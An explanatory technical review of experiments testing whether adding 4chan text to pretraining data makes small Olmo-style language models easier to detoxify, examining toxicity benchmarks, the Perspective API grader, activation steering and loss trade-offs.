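# Does toxic pretraining text make a language model easier to detoxify? The ablation experiments

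## What these experiments vary and what they measure

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model processes billions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal weights to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Post-training is everything developers do next to make the base model usable, such as training it to answer questions or to decline dangerous requests.

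Some web text is abusive, and base models trained on it produce abusive text. Developers can delete this text before pretraining or detoxify the model afterwards. Detoxification means any step after pretraining that aims to lower the toxicity of the model's output. Doing both would seem to lower toxicity more than doing either alone.

Researchers have tested that assumption with pretraining ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models from scratch and change one property of the data. Here they change the toxic share, the percentage of pretraining tokens that count as toxic. Each study defines "toxic" differently, but it always means text labeled rude, hateful or abusive, either by a classifier or because of its source.

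Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known series in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They tested the copies on ToxiGen, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output. The copy with no 4chan text scored 41.40, and the copy with 10% scored 49.50. They then applied the same weak steering to both copies, a method that adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. The clean copy's score fell by about 12%, to 36.30, while the 4chan copy's fell by about 67%, to 16.25.

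### Producing, recognising and suppressing toxic text

Does 4chan make a model more toxic, then? That question runs together three others, and their answers need not agree.

To measure how toxic the base model is before any detoxification, researchers give it the opening of a text, let it continue, and score the continuation for toxicity. The figures 41.40 and 49.50 were both measured this way.

The experiments measure how well a model can tell toxic text from harmless text, which does not require it to write anything offensive. Li and colleagues showed each model a ToxiGen statement after four worked examples and had it answer yes or no, counting a statement as toxic if human annotators had rated it above 2.5. Performance improved consistently as the toxic share grew. They also trained probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a model's activations, to test whether the concept of toxicity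 can be read from those activations. A model can get better at recognizing toxic text while its own output becomes more toxic, as happened when the share of 4chan text increased up to 20%.

Treated toxicity is how toxic the model is after a detoxification treatment, and it can only be interpreted if the treatment is specified. Prompting, which takes the fewest resources, gives the model a written instruction to be respectful. The 4chan series relies mainly on inference-time intervention (ITI), a form of steering that shifts activations in selected parts of the network. Other treatments change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

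Treated toxicity can be misleading on its own, because a model too damaged to produce sentences also stops producing insults. Researchers therefore also track cross-entropy loss, the average prediction error on ordinary text, and read a rise after detoxification as harm to general ability. The fair test is a matched-loss comparison, which compares the treated toxicity of two models at equal loss, so that neither looks less toxic just because it is more damaged. The weak-steering pair comes close to this standard. Loss rose by only 0.03 in each model, from 2.60 to 2.63 for the clean copy and from 2.62 to 2.65 for the 4chan copy.

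Some studies measure safety more broadly with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Others test whether safety training survives benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data such as school mathematics. Neither measure is a toxicity score, since a model that swears freely may still refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

### The clean text and the 4chan text

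The clean data in these experiments comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large scrape of the web. Its makers used a rather crude filter, dropping every document that contained any word from a public list of obscenities (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Toxicity of the Commons*). "Clean" therefore means free of certain words. Such a filter could keep a politely worded essay on racial inferiority and remove a leaflet on sexual health. Li and colleagues accordingly hedge, describing C4 as almost purely non-toxic.

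The toxic data comes from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which presents a dataset of 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan. Users post anonymously, and the site regularly deletes old threads. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), an earlier study of /pol/, describes it as to some extent a containment board, meant to keep material that is distasteful even by 4chan's standards from disrupting the other boards. Many of its posters subscribe to the alt-right, and racism and xenophobia are common.

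Li and colleagues label text by its source and treat this material as almost completely toxic. Every token from the board counts towards the toxic share, whether or not its post insults anyone. The board also has its own slang, such as "anon" for a fellow poster and "kek" for a laugh. Raising the toxic share therefore also raises the share of forum slang and forum argument, so a difference between two copies of the model could be due to the toxicity, the forum style or both.

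### The test prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from a large corpus of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about twelve tokens long on average, is the prompt, and the model writes the rest. Many of the prompts look innocent, and some of those most likely to lead to toxic text only open a quotation or break off after words like "full of". When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued the non-toxic prompts 25 times each, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of them.

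That test leans towards open abuse, while *ToxiGen* covers subtler toxicity. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 sample statements to continue, and so generated 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half benign. Of these, 98.2% contain no slur, swearword or other profanity. A toxic statement of this kind might be that a group is good at sport and entertainment but was bred for nothing else.

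For the 4chan series, Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from each of the two sets and had each model continue them. They used ToxiGen both as a source of prompts for measuring output toxicity and as a labelled test of how well a model recognizes toxicity. A lower "ToxiGen score" can therefore mean that a model's output is less toxic or that the model is worse at recognizing toxicity, so a reader has to check which one a paper is reporting.

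### The grader

A classifier called the Perspective API scored all those continuations. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered it for free since 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that other people would probably leave the conversation.

Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective API score as the probability that a text is toxic, and they call anything above 0.5 toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix unlike any real forum, so a score reflects the classifier's confidence under that mix rather than the severity of the abuse. The tool works reasonably well for rough sorting, though better on human prose than on machine prose.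 Gehman and colleagues' own judgements matched it on 88% of a sample of web documents and on 80% of a sample of GPT-2 outputs.

Perspective is less suited to ToxiGen. Hartvigsen and colleagues show examples of toxic statements that Perspective rates as neutral, and of harmless ones that it flags because they mention a minority. A steered model that stopped producing slurs but still produced stereotypes could therefore score much better than it should. This matters especially for the copies trained on 4chan text, which was full of the explicit abuse that Perspective detects most easily.

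Perspective also changes over time, usually without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the sentences were the same. That is a drop of 46%, though the paper's text gives 49%. They then rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model moved up from 35th place to 23rd.

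Scores within a single study can still be compared, provided that the researchers scored all their models at about the same time. On that condition, 16.25 can fairly be compared with 36.30, but not with a figure from a 2021 paper. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran every competing method before comparing any of them with their own.

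Perspective will shut down permanently after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February, so teams without access can no longer get it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text, but the archive has no scores for the output of newly trained models. Anyone who repeats the 4chan series in 2027 will need a different classifier, and will have to rescore the original outputs with it to make the results comparable. Detoxify, the most used open substitute, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, so its scores reflect much the same idea of toxicity.

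### Why developers filter, and where the doubts came from

The case for filtering is that models reproduce the kind of text they are trained on. Gehman and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2. When they continued its pretraining on non-toxic web documents, the share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%. When they used toxic documents instead, the share rose to 77%.

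Builders of open training sets filter them in various ways. Arnett and colleagues describe blocklists of web addresses (FineWeb and the Llama 3 data), word lists (C4), and classifiers, such as the small ones trained for the Dolma corpus to spot hate and sexual content. The more recent pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) makes finer distinctions, using language models to grade web text on five levels of risk, with the stated aim of keeping informative material. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) also lists alternatives to deletion, including adding demonstrations of safe behaviour and annotating toxic passages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (June 2026), by Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, reports that current pipelines often combine language identification, quality filters and toxicity classifiers.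 Filtering still appears to be the normal choice, although "often" is not a count and developers vary in how much they disclose about what they remove.

Filtering out toxic text can also remove harmless text. Arnett and colleagues note that blocking pornography also removes text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English, and that in one set of historical newspapers a supposedly obscene word always referred to a female dog or another animal. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that filtering made models less prone to toxic output but also worse at generalising and at identifying toxicity.

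In *Llama 2*, by contrast, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta say they "refrained from aggressively filtering" the pretraining data, partly to keep the base model useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, interpret this to mean that Meta did no toxicity filtering and left the problem to later training. Touvron and colleagues also report that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety, but they give no figures. They warn that the base model needs further safety work before deployment.

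Li and colleagues developed a remark of this kind into a hypothesis with a mechanism. Lee and colleagues (2024) had found that DPO bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text but leaves them in place, and Qi and colleagues (2023) had found that later fine-tuning can remove most of a model's safety training, even when nobody intends harm. Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training cannot delete a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might do better to make its representation of toxicity more distinct. A concept that is rare in pretraining may share its internal direction with unrelated concepts, so steering against it disturbs them too. More examples should give the concept its own direction, so that steering against it affects other concepts less.

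This claim differs from the one in the Llama 2 paper, where Touvron and colleagues discuss how many examples safety training needs. Li and colleagues predict lower toxicity after a given amount of detoxification. Either claim could be true without the other. Li and colleagues also describe their results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one-billion-parameter models, a single toxic source and two training runs per mixture.

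## The 4chan series: how the models were built and how they behave untreated

Li and colleagues used the design of Olmo-1B but not its weights. The Allen Institute for AI released the model in 2024 with its data and training code.

Every mixture contains the same amount of C4 text, about 20.1 billion tokens. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, which raised the total to up to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, using different random seeds (a seed typically sets the starting weights and the order of the data). They describe the 25% mixture as deliberately exaggerated and advise against using it. They included it to make sure that the best share fell within the range.

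Each run took at most 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so all twelve took no more than about 2,300 processor-hours. The models are small and were trained briefly. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the official 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as each of these models.

### How large are the models?

Li and colleagues describe Olmo-1B as having 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 1,024, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Groeneveld and colleagues list 16 layers, 16 heads and a hidden size of 2,048 for the same model. The two configurations have very different numbers of parameters, the adjustable weights that the "1B" in the name refers to.

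The OLMo paper gives enough detail to estimate both. With L layers and hidden size d, the attention part of each layer has about 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part has 3dh, where h is about 8/3 of d, rounded up to a multiple of 128. The vocabulary table adds 50,304 × d, and it counts once because the 1B model uses the same table for input and output. The total is therefore

N ≈ L(4d² + 3dh) + 50,304d

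This gives 0.91 billion parameters for 16 layers of width 2,048 and 0.36 billion for 24 layers of width 1,024. The narrower shape could reach a billion only if h were about eleven times the hidden size, instead of a little under three times.

The simplest explanation is that the description contains a mistake and the actual runs used the standard Olmo-1B shape. The amount of data fits that explanation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a large set of controlled pretraining runs, describes 100 tokens per parameter as five times the "Chinchilla" ratio, a common rule for balancing model size and data within a fixed amount of computing. The ratio is therefore 20 tokens per parameter, which makes 20.1 billion tokens almost exactly right for a one-billion-parameter model. But many researchers train small models for longer than the rule suggests, so the amount of data doesn't settle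 the question. The answer matters for knowing at what model size the results hold, but it doesn't affect comparisons between the copies, which presumably all have the same shape.

The learning-rate schedule is also unclear. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training, which is called a warm-up. Groeneveld and colleagues list a 2,000-step warm-up for their 1B model, at about 4 million tokens per step. The same warm-up would take up 8 billion tokens, or 40% of the clean run. Li and colleagues presumably shortened it, but they do not report their settings.

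### How much 4chan text does each share contain?

The token totals do not quite match the stated shares. If 4chan text makes up 25% of all tokens and there are 20.1 billion tokens of clean text, the total should be 20.1 / 0.75, or 26.8 billion. If "25%" instead means a quarter of the amount of clean text, the total should be 20.1 × 1.25, or 25.1 billion. The reported total is 25.7 billion, which lies between the two. With that total, 4chan text would make up 5.6 billion tokens, which is 21.8% of the mixture and equal to 27.9% of the amount of clean text.

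The 4chan text may have run short, since the dataset has about 131 million posts containing text, and 5.6 billion tokens would require an average of 43 tokens from every post. This is a guess, and Li and colleagues do not report how much of the dataset they used or whether they repeated any of it. The discrepancy matters little for the 10% mixture, which most of their later comparisons use, because it contains between 2.0 and 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan text on either reading.

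### Untreated toxicity

Before any detoxification, the 10% 4chan copy was more toxic than the clean copy on both benchmarks. It scored 49.50 on ToxiGen, 8 points (20%) higher than the clean copy. On RealToxicityPrompts, it scored 46.08, which was 48% higher than the clean copy's 31.15.

The prompts probably explain much of that difference. Half of the ToxiGen statements are already hostile to a minority, so even a model trained on clean text has something toxic to continue and starts from a higher toxicity score. Many of the RealToxicityPrompts openings are innocuous, so the toxicity of the output depends more on the model's own tendencies. Perspective's weakness on subtle prejudice may also reduce the measured gap on ToxiGen.

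Li and colleagues print exact untreated scores only for the 0% and 10% mixtures. For the rest, they show a bar chart of ToxiGen scores. They describe toxicity as rising with the toxic share between 0% and 20%, but don't say whether this continues at 25%. They say the scale runs from 0 to 100, but not how they combined the scores of 3,000 continuations. The result could be an average Perspective score or the percentage of continuations above some cut-off, and these two measures can behave quite differently.

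The chart's error bars show one standard deviation, but two runs per mixture give only a very rough estimate of how much the random seed affects toxicity scores. A 15-point gap on RealToxicityPrompts would be surprisingly large for chance alone, and its direction agrees with what Gehman and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents. The 8-point gap on ToxiGen is weaker evidence taken alone. Anyone with access to a toxicity classifier could check the effect of seeds without training new models, by comparing the scores of three 1B models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on C4 with different seeds and released.

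### General ability

Li and colleagues also tested whether 4chan text made the models worse at other tasks. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%. They added eight shorter benchmarks, covering areas including school science, everyday physical reasoning and sentence completion. One of these, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

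| Toxic share | MMLU (%) | Mean of eight benchmarks | BoolQ | Mean of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.510 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.509 |
| 10% | 32.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.511 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.509 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.511 |
| 25% | 31.4 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.509 |

The last column is recalculated from the individual scores in Li and colleagues' paper. Almost all the variation in the eight-benchmark mean comes from BoolQ, and the six mixtures score practically the same without it. BoolQ also deserves the least weight here. Magnusson and colleagues tested ten benchmarks on models of up to one billion parameters and found trivial results only on BoolQ. The 10% copy's apparent drop to 0.50 is therefore weak evidence of damage.

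The flat result on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, may mean that the test was too hard to show a difference. Every copy scored 0.25 or 0.26, about what guessing would give, so the scores had little room to fall. Scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and SciQ, another science test, had ample room to fall but stayed at about 0.70 and 0.79 across the copies.

The MMLU scores rise at every step from 0% to 20%, then fall at 25%. Li and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that a moderate amount of toxic data can improve general ability, but in the appendix they describe ability as largely unaffected. The evidence favours the appendix. The whole gain is 1.6 points, and Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the seed could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks for some datasets. With noise that large, the difference between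 two mixtures, each averaged over two seeds, would also have a standard deviation of 2 points.

Still, five equally good models would fall into ascending order by chance only once in 120 times, so a small real improvement is possible, though testing for one would require more seeds.

These figures are hard to compare with those in other papers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) explains that small base models often need multiple-choice questions in the "cloze" format, in which the researcher compares the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking for a letter. The choice of format can change a score considerably, and Li and colleagues do not state which one they used for MMLU. Groeneveld and colleagues report a mean of 60.4% for the official Olmo-1B on the same eight benchmarks, against 52% for the clean copy here. The clean copy's far shorter training probably accounts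 for most of that gap, but differences in scoring may account for some.

### Recognising toxicity

Li and colleagues plot the results of the yes/no test on ToxiGen statements as a curve, without giving the accuracies. The curve shows that the models trained on more 4chan text did better, but readers can't calculate by how much.

The gain seems to come from the subject matter rather than from a general improvement at answering yes/no questions. BoolQ also consists of yes/no questions, and scores on it did not rise with the toxic share. The probe results support this explanation too.

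It is less clear whether the models learned a general concept of toxicity or only became familiar with the particular prejudices that both /pol/ and ToxiGen contain. ToxiGen consists of statements about minorities, and /pol/ posters discuss minorities constantly. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* counted the people, places and groups that posters mention, and found "Jews" in 963,398 posts, more than "America" or "Europe". A model trained on these posts has already seen many of the stereotypes in ToxiGen. Testing the models on kinds of abuse that are rare on /pol/ would help distinguish the two possibilities.

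### The extra tokens

Li and colleagues trained every copy on the same amount of clean C4 text, so any weakness in the 4chan copies cannot come from having less of it. That would have been a possible explanation if they had fixed the total amount of text and replaced some of the C4 text with 4chan posts.

The copies with more toxic text also train for longer. The 10% copy processes about 11% more tokens than the clean copy, and the 25% copy about 28% more. More training generally improves a model's internal representations, possibly including its representation of toxicity, so some of the apparent benefit of toxic text could come from the extra training.

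Two published results make this less worrying. Cross-entropy loss was slightly higher for the 10% copy than for the clean one, so two billion extra tokens of 4chan did not act as useful general training. Li and colleagues also compared MMLU scores at equal token counts (the scores in the table), and the 4chan copies did not fall behind.

However, the equal-token comparison brings back the problem that the main design avoids, because the copies had processed different amounts of C4 text. If the 4chan posts were spread evenly through training, only about 16 billion of the first 20.1 billion tokens that the 20% copy processed were clean. The fully trained copies differ instead in their total number of tokens. Li and colleagues report the equal-token check only for MMLU, and not for toxicity, either untreated or after steering.

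Training a model on 22.3 billion tokens of C4 alone would have answered the question for the 10% mixture. Two seeds would have taken less than 400 processor-hours, a small addition to the twelve existing runs.

### The source

Toxicity is harder to separate from the other differences between 4chan and C4. Li and colleagues count all the 4chan text as toxic, but most of the posts are not toxic by Perspective's definition, which they also adopt. Papasavva and colleagues ran every post with text through Perspective in January 2020. They found that 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 27% for severe toxicity, a stricter measure that gives less weight to friendly swearing.

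If toxic and harmless posts are about equally long, the 10% mixture contains less than 4% toxic text by this standard, and the 25% mixture about 9%. These figures are probably too low, because Perspective is weak at detecting subtle prejudice and /pol/ discusses its conspiracy theories in coded vocabulary that an outsider might not recognise as hostile. But even after a large upward correction, much of the data would still be harmless forum chatter. The experiment therefore varies exposure to 4chan as a whole, including its toxicity.

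C4 and the /pol/ dataset are both large. C4 comes from a single crawl of the web in April 2019 and consists mostly of ordinary pages. The /pol/ data consists of short posts in threads that average about 40 posts each, where users refer to one another by post number. Politics is the main topic: the board had 390,000 posts on the day of the 2016 US presidential election, more than three times its daily average, and Donald Trump is the name that comes up most often. The dataset stores the posts with their web markup, and Li and colleagues do not describe how they cleaned it.

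These differences suggest another explanation for the main result of the series, the large drop in toxicity after steering. A model trained on C4 and 4chan might learn to represent the two sources separately, because telling them apart helps it predict the next token. Much of its abusive output would then resemble 4chan posts, and steering it away from toxicity could work largely by steering it away from 4chan.

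The drop in toxicity would still be real on this account, but it might not carry over to ordinary web data. Toxic text on the web is scattered across news comments, blogs and forums, with no common style for a model to learn. A developer who stopped filtering such text might not get a model as easy to steer as the 4chan copy.

To test this, researchers would need a mixture that adds forum text without the abuse, and the series has none. Moderated forums could supply some of that text. Magnusson and colleagues varied only the forum text by training models on one large dataset with and without its Reddit posts. The 4chan data itself offers a closer match, because Papasavva and colleagues published Perspective scores along with the posts. Researchers could train one copy of the model on low-scoring posts and another on high-scoring posts. Both sets of posts would have the same slang, politics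 and thread format, and differ mainly in how abusive they are.

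## Toxicity after steering and prompting

Li and colleagues detoxified their models mainly with steering and a written instruction, neither of which needs further training. For steering they used inference-time intervention (ITI), which three of the four had helped develop to make a language model's answers more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that a probe could identify true answers from the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, far more reliably than the model produced them. If the model already contained this information, shifting its activations towards "true" might improve its answers. Detoxification uses the same procedure, with toxicity as the concept instead of truth.

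### How inference-time intervention works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a short list of numbers, called its activation. The model adds the outputs of all the heads to a running vector for the current token and passes the result to the next layer. ITI changes the outputs of a few heads just before this addition.

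The procedure starts with statements that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Researchers run each statement through the model and record every head's activation at the last token. They train one probe per head on four fifths of the statements and test it on the rest. A probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights form a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving an activation along this direction raises the probe's estimate of how likely the text is to be harmless.

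Many heads carry little information about the concept. In LLaMA-7B, many of the truthfulness probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. Researchers therefore rank the heads by probe accuracy and steer only the top ones. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in Olmo-1B, which has either 256 or 384 in total, depending on which published description of its shape applies. In LLaMA-7B, Li, Patel and colleagues raised the model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 35.4% by steering every head, and to 42.3% by steering only the best ones.

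ITI then adds a fixed shift to the selected heads at every token the model generates. Leaving out the layer's feed-forward part, the calculation is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ(aₕ + ασₕθₕ)

Here xₗ is the running vector that enters layer l, aₕ is the output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that converts this output to the width of the running vector. The shift is ασₕθₕ, where θₕ is the direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength, which the researcher chooses. For heads that aren't selected, θₕ is zero. Li and colleagues set α to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong), so even weak steering shifts each selected head's output by four standard deviations.

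The steering direction can be the probe's weights, or it can run from the average activation for one class of statement to the average for the other. Li, Patel and colleagues tried both on LLaMA-7B. The probe weights scored 34.8% and the direction between averages scored 42.3%, so they used the averages in most of their experiments. Li and colleagues do not specify which they applied to the 4chan models.

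Steering LLaMA-7B in a random direction gave a score of 31.2%, barely above the unsteered 30.5%, so the improvement depended on the choice of direction. Li and colleagues report no such control for the 4chan models. It would be useful there because a model that learned 4chan's style from a tenth of its training text might lose it under any sufficiently large disturbance.

### The published scores

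Li and colleagues use two methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) as baselines. MEDA puts a numerical tag such as "toxicity: 0.1" in front of training text. INST instead uses a sentence that states whether the text is toxic. At test time, the researcher puts the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.

The last column of the table converts cross-entropy loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (assuming natural logarithms, as is standard). A perplexity of 14 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

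| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 13.5 |
| Clean, prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 13.7 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 17.8 |
| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 | 15.0 |
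| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 | 25.3 |

The 10% copy starts out more toxic than the clean copy, but it is the less toxic of the two on both tests with prompting or with steering at any of the three strengths. The reversal is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where weak steering lowered the clean copy's score by 20% and the 10% copy's by 56%.

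Li and colleagues claim that the weakly steered 10% copy beats all the baselines at the lowest loss. The claim holds against MEDA, INST, SFT and DPO. SFT and DPO lowered the clean copy's scores by less than 4 points. But the strongly steered clean copy scored 13.33 on RealToxicityPrompts, lower than the weakly steered 10% copy's 20.09. The clean copy also had a lower loss than that copy's 2.65, both with prompting and with weak steering.

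Weak steering raised the loss equally in both copies, but strong steering raised it by 0.28 in the clean copy and by 0.61 in the 10% copy. This is unexpected under the hypothesis that a more distinct concept of toxicity lets developers steer with fewer side effects. One possible reason is that the steering strength, α, is measured in standard deviations. If activations in the 10% copy vary more along the toxicity direction, the same α produces a larger push. Comparing the two copies at the same α would then make the 10% copy look better on toxicity and worse on loss.

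### The dip at 10%

Li and colleagues steered the models trained on all six mixtures at three strengths and measured their toxicity on ToxiGen. At each strength, toxicity falls as the toxic share of the training data rises from 0% to 10%, then rises again but stays below its level at 0%. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size trained on this much data, and they advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

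The mixtures are five percentage points apart, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between 5% and 15%. The curve also covers only ToxiGen, so it is unclear whether toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts would dip in the same way.

The chart compares mixtures at equal steering strength, and Li and colleagues report losses after steering only for the 0% and 10% models. Steering may have raised the loss of the 15% and 20% models by more or less than it raised the 10% model's. If the difference was large, a different mixture could have the lowest toxicity when the models are compared at equal loss.

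Choosing the 10% mixture for its best-in-test ToxiGen score and then reporting that score also makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because a mixture with lucky training runs is more likely to be chosen. This bias is probably small compared with the 20-point gap, and it affects RealToxicityPrompts less because that test wasn't used to choose the mixture.

The rebound has no tested explanation. Copies with more 4chan text start out more toxic, so a shift of fixed strength has more toxicity to remove. One guess is that toxicity becomes easier to steer up to about 10% 4chan text, but only slightly easier beyond that. The higher starting toxicity would then outweigh the improvement, and the curve would turn upwards.

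### Comparing the copies at equal loss

The published scores allow a rough comparison of the two copies at equal loss. The copies never have exactly the same loss after steering, but linear interpolation between the clean copy's two nearest settings gives an estimate of its score at a given loss.

Take the weakly steered 10% copy, with a loss of 2.65. The clean copy had a loss of 2.63 under weak steering and 2.72 under medium steering. The target lies 0.02 above the first of these, out of a distance of 0.09, which is 22% of the way. Between those settings the clean copy's ToxiGen score fell by 7.99 points, from 36.30 to 28.31. Its estimated score at a loss of 2.65 is therefore

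36.30 − 0.222 × 7.99 ≈ 34.5

The 10% copy scored 16.25, about 18 points lower. For the medium-steered 10% copy, with a loss of 2.85, the estimate lies 81% of the way between the clean copy's medium and strong settings. The same steps give all four comparisons:

| Loss | Test | Clean copy (estimated) | 10% copy | Lead of the 10% copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ToxiGen | 34.5 | 16.25 | 18.3 |
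| 2.65 | RealToxicityPrompts | 23.8 | 20.09 | 3.8 |
| 2.85 | ToxiGen | 21.4 | 8.19 | 13.2 |
| 2.85 | RealToxicityPrompts | 14.7 | 14.28 | 0.4 |

This comparison is recalculated from table averages that Li and colleagues report without error bars. Their chart of ToxiGen scores includes error bars, but they have no such chart for RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, the 10% copy has a large lead at both losses. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead is modest after weak steering and practically zero after medium steering. At a loss of 2.88, the clean copy leads on RealToxicityPrompts, with a score of 13.33 after strong steering against an estimated 13.7 for the 10% copy.

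A lead of 0.4 points is too small to interpret. The losses are given to only two decimal places, and an error of 0.01 would be enough to remove the lead. If the scores are percentages of toxic continuations, sampling 3,000 prompts would alone give such a difference a standard error of up to about 1 point. The 3.8-point lead is well above that, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training seeds, which could be larger.

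The straight line also slightly favours the 10% copy. As steering gets stronger, each further reduction in toxicity raises the clean copy's loss by more, so its real curve probably lies below the line. If so, its true toxicity scores at losses of 2.65 and 2.85 are a little lower than the estimates.

*GAPS* (2026), a paper on applying steering only where it is needed, compares methods by their perplexity at equal toxicity. The clean and 10% copies can be compared in a similar way, using loss. On ToxiGen, the clean copy needed strong steering to reach a toxicity score of 19.82, at a loss of 2.88, while the 10% copy reached a lower score at a loss of 2.65. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% copy reached 14.28 at a loss of 2.85. The clean copy would have reached the same score at a loss of about 2.86, so a developer who cared only about that test would gain almost nothing from the 4chan text at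 this level of toxicity.

### What strong steering costs

The lowest scores in the series, 2.63 and 7.11, come from the 10% copy under strong steering, which badly damaged the model and raised its perplexity from about 14 to about 25. The clean copy ended at about 18 under the same setting. No result shows how toxic it would be if steered hard enough to reach 25, so the 10% copy's lowest scores have no fair comparison. Li and colleagues also used strong steering in their tests with adversarial prompts, so the same damage applies there.

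How much damage is acceptable depends on the use, but other researchers set tighter limits. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of three steering methods on three open models and plotted toxicity against perplexity on Wikipedia text. It cut off the plots where perplexity had risen by 3 points, to exclude nonsensical output. By that limit, weak steering would be acceptable for both copies in the 4chan series, but medium steering would be acceptable only for the clean copy, not the 10% copy. The limit is somewhat arbitrary and the test text differs, but it suggests that the weak-steering results deserve the most attention.

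Steering can make a model's output nonsensical. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used ITI to steer a model away from the subject of bananas, it switched to computer code while continuing a fairy tale that never mentioned bananas. Li and colleagues measure loss on ordinary web text, which can partly detect this problem but does not show whether the continuations they scored were readable.

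The same study gives a rough idea of how well ITI usually works. ITI reduced toxicity by 35% in Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), 36% in Qwen 2.5 (7B) and 62% in Gemma 2 (2B) when perplexity could rise by at most 5% and MMLU scores could drop slightly. Weak steering, which raised perplexity by about 3% in each copy of the 4chan series, reduced the clean copy's toxicity by only 12% on ToxiGen and 20% on RealToxicityPrompts.

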